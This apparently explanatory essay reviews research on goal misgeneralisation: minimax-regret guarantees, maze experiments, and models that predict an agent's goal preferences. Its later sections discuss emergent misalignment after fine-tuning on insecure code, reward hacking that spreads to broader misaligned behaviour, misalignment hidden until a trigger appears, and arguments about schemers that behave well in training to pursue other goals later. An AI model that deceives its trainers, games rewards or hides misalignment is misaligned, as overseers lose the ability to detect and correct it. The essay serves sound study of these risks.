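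Let $\alpha$ be the share of training levels that are distinguishing and $\beta$ the share of deployment levels that are, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. Real training does not find the exact optimum, so suppose it stops at a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy meets this standard in training but pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best return there.

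Suppose that 0.1% of training mazes are distinguishing and that training gets within 1% of the best average. A mouse that always runs to the corner does as well as possible in the other 99.9% and loses at most 1 in each distinguishing maze. Its average loss is at most 0.001, a tenth of the loss allowed under the standard. If every maze in deployment is distinguishing and $C$ is 0.5, the same mouse loses more than half of the possible return. If 5% of the training mazes had been distinguishing, with the same loss in each, its average training loss would have exceeded 0.025, which is too high to meet the standard.

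The theorem shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal, but not that it is likely to. Many policies meet the standard, and the learner's inductive bias determines which one training produces.

Minimax regret has no such gap. Write $G_\theta(\pi)$ for the regret of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the intended goal. If the worst-case regret of $\pi$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest that any policy achieves, then for every deployment distribution $Q$ over the same levels,

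$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\big[G_\theta(\pi)\big]\;\le\;\max_\theta G_\theta(\pi)\;\le\;\varepsilon$$

An average cannot exceed the largest value that goes into it, which gives the left-hand inequality. The right-hand one holds because the agent sees the whole level. A single policy can then do the best thing in each level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, the mouse that runs to the corner fails the test, since its regret is above 0.5 in some maze, however rare that maze is. (If the agent cannot see the whole level, even the best policy may have some regret, and the guarantee weakens by that amount.)

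The proof does not depend on the proxy, so a designer does not need to know which wrong goals to worry about. But the same $\varepsilon$ is much harder to achieve in the worst case than on average. A training run can come within 1% of the best average without meeting a maze that occurs once in a million. Coming within 1% in the worst case requires finding and solving that maze, so the designer's problem becomes one of search rather than of choosing the right goal.

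It also assumes that the developer can train on distinguishing levels once the search has found them, and that the reward is correct in those levels. Suppose the designers had written the reward as "reach the corner" because the cheese was always there. An adversary that looks for high regret would then measure regret for the wrong goal, and training would reinforce that goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that reward functions may well be wrong in unusual cases, which are the cases that matter here.

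### Grid-world tests of minimax regret

Experiments tested the theory in three kinds of maze, varying the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%. Ordinary training drew levels at random, with that share held fixed. The table shows roughly how large the share had to be for ordinary training to produce the intended goal.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
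| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Below these shares, agents kept their skill, since they still did well in ordinary levels and reached the corner or the dish in distinguishing ones. The 2% that was enough for the coin game is therefore not enough in general.

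The alternatives used adversarial environment design. One method stored the levels with the highest estimated regret and replayed them. Another, ACCEL, also made small random changes to stored levels. Both increased the proportion of distinguishing levels in most tests. With the cheese in the corner, every regret-based method learned the intended goal from a mixture with 1% distinguishing levels, and some did so with a smaller share.

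ACCEL did best when a separate program computed the highest possible return in each maze, so ACCEL only had to estimate the agent's average return. It then learned the intended goal in all three kinds of maze, even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. Such a program is rarely available outside small puzzles. Without one, the methods estimated the highest possible return in a level by using the highest return the agent had ever achieved there. This estimate was poor in the mazes with many keys and few chests, because agents seldom achieved a high return by chance, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training.

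In the main tests, ACCEL could change walls and starting positions but could not move the cheese out of the corner, so it could not create distinguishing levels when the original mixture contained none. Agents trained with a version that could move the cheese learned the intended goal even then.

### Predicting preferences from training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) asked whether it is possible to predict which goal an agent will pursue, rather than how to prevent it from pursuing the wrong one. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 trained on one object and then another. They then tested each agent on 276 pairings of 24 objects, some of which had colours or shapes that never appeared in training.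 For each pairing, they ran 100 mazes and recorded which object the agent reached first.

Nothing in training required these choices to be consistent. To check whether they were, Brown and Young gave each object a single score $s$ for each agent and assumed that the agent would choose object $A$ over object $B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}$$

When fitted to three quarters of an agent's pairings, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairings, excluding near-ties. This figure is an average over a larger set of 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects in the maze. An agent's choices between unfamiliar objects therefore follow something close to a ranking.

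On average, shape influenced the rankings more than colour did, which Brown and Young attribute to a known preference for shape in convolutional networks. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. In an earlier maze, Langosco and colleagues found that colour had more influence. When an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Both teams trained networks on images with PPO, so a general preference for shape doesn't explain both results. Which feature an agent follows seems to depend on the particular colours and shapes and on how they appear in the image.

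Goals from early training also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the later one had less effect. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers. Training on a goal raises its value to a fixed level, and other objects gain value according to their similarity to it. In the simplest case, where all values start at zero, an object $x$ ends up with this fraction of the value of the training goal $g$:

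$$\frac{x^{\top}Mg}{g^{\top}Mg}$$

Here $x$ and $g$ are lists of zeros and ones that record each object's features, and $M$ is a table of similarities between features, fitted to the agents' choices. With the published table, after training on a red cross, a blue cross has 63% of the red cross's value and a red diamond has only 29%.

The same table explains the effects of two-stage training. After training on a red diamond, a red cross already has 42% of the value it needs. The second stage supplies only the other 58%, so crosses gain less than they would in training from scratch. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, the blue diamond keeps about 91% of its value. No blue diamond appears in the second stage, so no reward discourages the agent from pursuing one.

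The model fitted to all the agents predicted the preferred object correctly in 87.7% of pairings, or 79.0% when Brown and Young discounted mazes in which the agent reached neither object. On that second measure, a version given only the last stage of training scored 71.7%, and one given all the stages without their order scored 78.6%. The earlier stages therefore matter, but their order adds little to the predictions overall. A model fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the two-stage agents much better than chance. The agents were small networks in one kind of maze, and each training history produced only one agent. A developer of a larger system would also have to know which features to list.

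### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models are also trained in stages. They learn to predict text, then to be helpful and harmless, and developers sometimes fine-tune them for a narrow task. Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that this fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour far outside the task. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts how Betley's team fine-tuned several models on replies that contained code with security vulnerabilities. The models learned to write insecure code, but also began to give toxic and otherwise harmful answers to general prompts. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

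Two control experiments help narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, so further training on code is not enough to produce it. Fine-tuning on insecure code that the data presented as educational did not have the effect either, so learning to write vulnerable code is not enough to change a model's general conduct, and the apparent reason for writing it seems to matter.

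One possible explanation is that the model has an implicit prior over the kinds of author that produce text. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into another person's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, whereas a teacher who demonstrates one is not. Fine-tuning on the unexplained code could raise the probability the model assigns to the first kind of author, and the model would then also produce that author's other behaviour. This resembles the maze result, where training on one feature changed the value of others.

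The title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests another explanation, which is that fine-tuning erodes the earlier safety training and lets older behaviour return. The controls are evidence against all fine-tuning doing equal damage, but the erosion could depend on the content of the data, so both explanations fit these results.

Later studies that Brown and Young cite suggest that insecure code is not a special case. In 2025 Mia Taylor and colleagues reported that models trained to exploit flaws in the scoring of harmless tasks also behaved in misaligned ways elsewhere. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues reported a similar effect when models exploited such flaws in the reinforcement learning used for production systems. Jan Dubiński and colleagues found in 2026 that common countermeasures can hide the misalignment, which then appears only in contexts that trigger it. A developer who tests a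 model without the trigger could wrongly conclude that the countermeasure had worked.

### Counting the goals that fit

Nobody can yet list the features that matter for an advanced system the way Brown and Young could for their mazes. Some researchers have instead tried to infer such a system's likely goals from how many goals would fit its training.

The best-known counting argument concerns *schemers*, models that behave well in training to help them pursue some other goal later. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) considers models that are goal-directed and understand their own situation. Among these, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour in training would serve it. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that fit the training data, so other things being equal,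 we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith prefers a "hazy" version, in which the many routes to scheming deserve substantial weight unless there is a reason to think training avoids them. This version does not derive probabilities from the count.

Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. There are 19,999 possible sums, so a function chosen at random from all those that fit the 992 problems would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. By the counting argument, the trained network should therefore be useless on new problems, but real networks trained on this task generalise.

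Belrose and Pope say that both counting arguments use the *principle of indifference*, which gives every possibility equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, just as one "uniform" prior over papayas made learning impossible and another made it easy. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a separate goal that training could fill in at random. They regard goals as a way of summarising behaviour, and conclude that the probability that scheming arises spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less.

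Defenders of counting arguments, including the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, replied that the arguments should count settings of a network's parameters, not functions. Far more settings produce simple functions than complex ones, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalise. This reply answers the parody, but it means that counting goals is no longer enough by itself, because each goal must be weighted by the number of parameter settings that produce it.

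Suppose one intended goal and 1,000 goals that lead to scheming all fit the training data. If they have equal weight, the intended goal has a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose each extra bit in a goal's description halves its weight. If the intended goal's description is ten bits shorter than each of the others, it has 1,024 times the weight of each, and its probability is 51%. If it is 20 bits shorter, its probability is 99.9%. A difference of a few bits can therefore change which kind of goal is more likely, and nobody has measured the description length of a goal in a large model.

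The participants also disagree about which goals are simple. In the discussion that followed the essay, one commenter argued that training should produce the simplest goal compatible with it, citing the coin game, where the agent learned to go for the coin even though countless strange rules would also have fitted the few levels with a randomly placed coin. Another replied that "have some arbitrary goal" is itself a short description, and that a capable schemer with any such goal would give the right answers in training. However, scheming requires extra computation, because the model must keep track of both its own plan and the behaviour its trainers want. This extra computation would make schemers less likely under a prior that penalises long computations, but not under one based only on program length.

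Carlsmith responded that someone can reasonably start with substantial weight on an outcome and turn out to be wrong, as a person who knew nothing about deep learning might have been about overfitting. He agreed that good evidence about which goals training favours should override the counting argument. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (May 2026) still states the argument with the same condition, that there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome.

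Belrose and Pope seem right that counting goals or functions establishes nothing without a prior. Their own estimate of 0.1% for scheming also needs a prior, because refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence against it. They only outline some reasons to think that training disfavours scheming, such as networks' tendency to learn functions that change gradually. Networks' success on new data is also weaker evidence against scheming than it looks, because the agents that ran past the coin had generalised very well to new levels, and only their goal was wrong.

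More varied training corrected those agents because the two goals led to different behaviour in some levels. A schemer that could recognise training would behave as intended in every level its developers could build, so in practice none of those levels would distinguish the two goals. The minimax regret guarantee would then not apply, since it requires that developers can train on the situations where the two goals lead to different behaviour.
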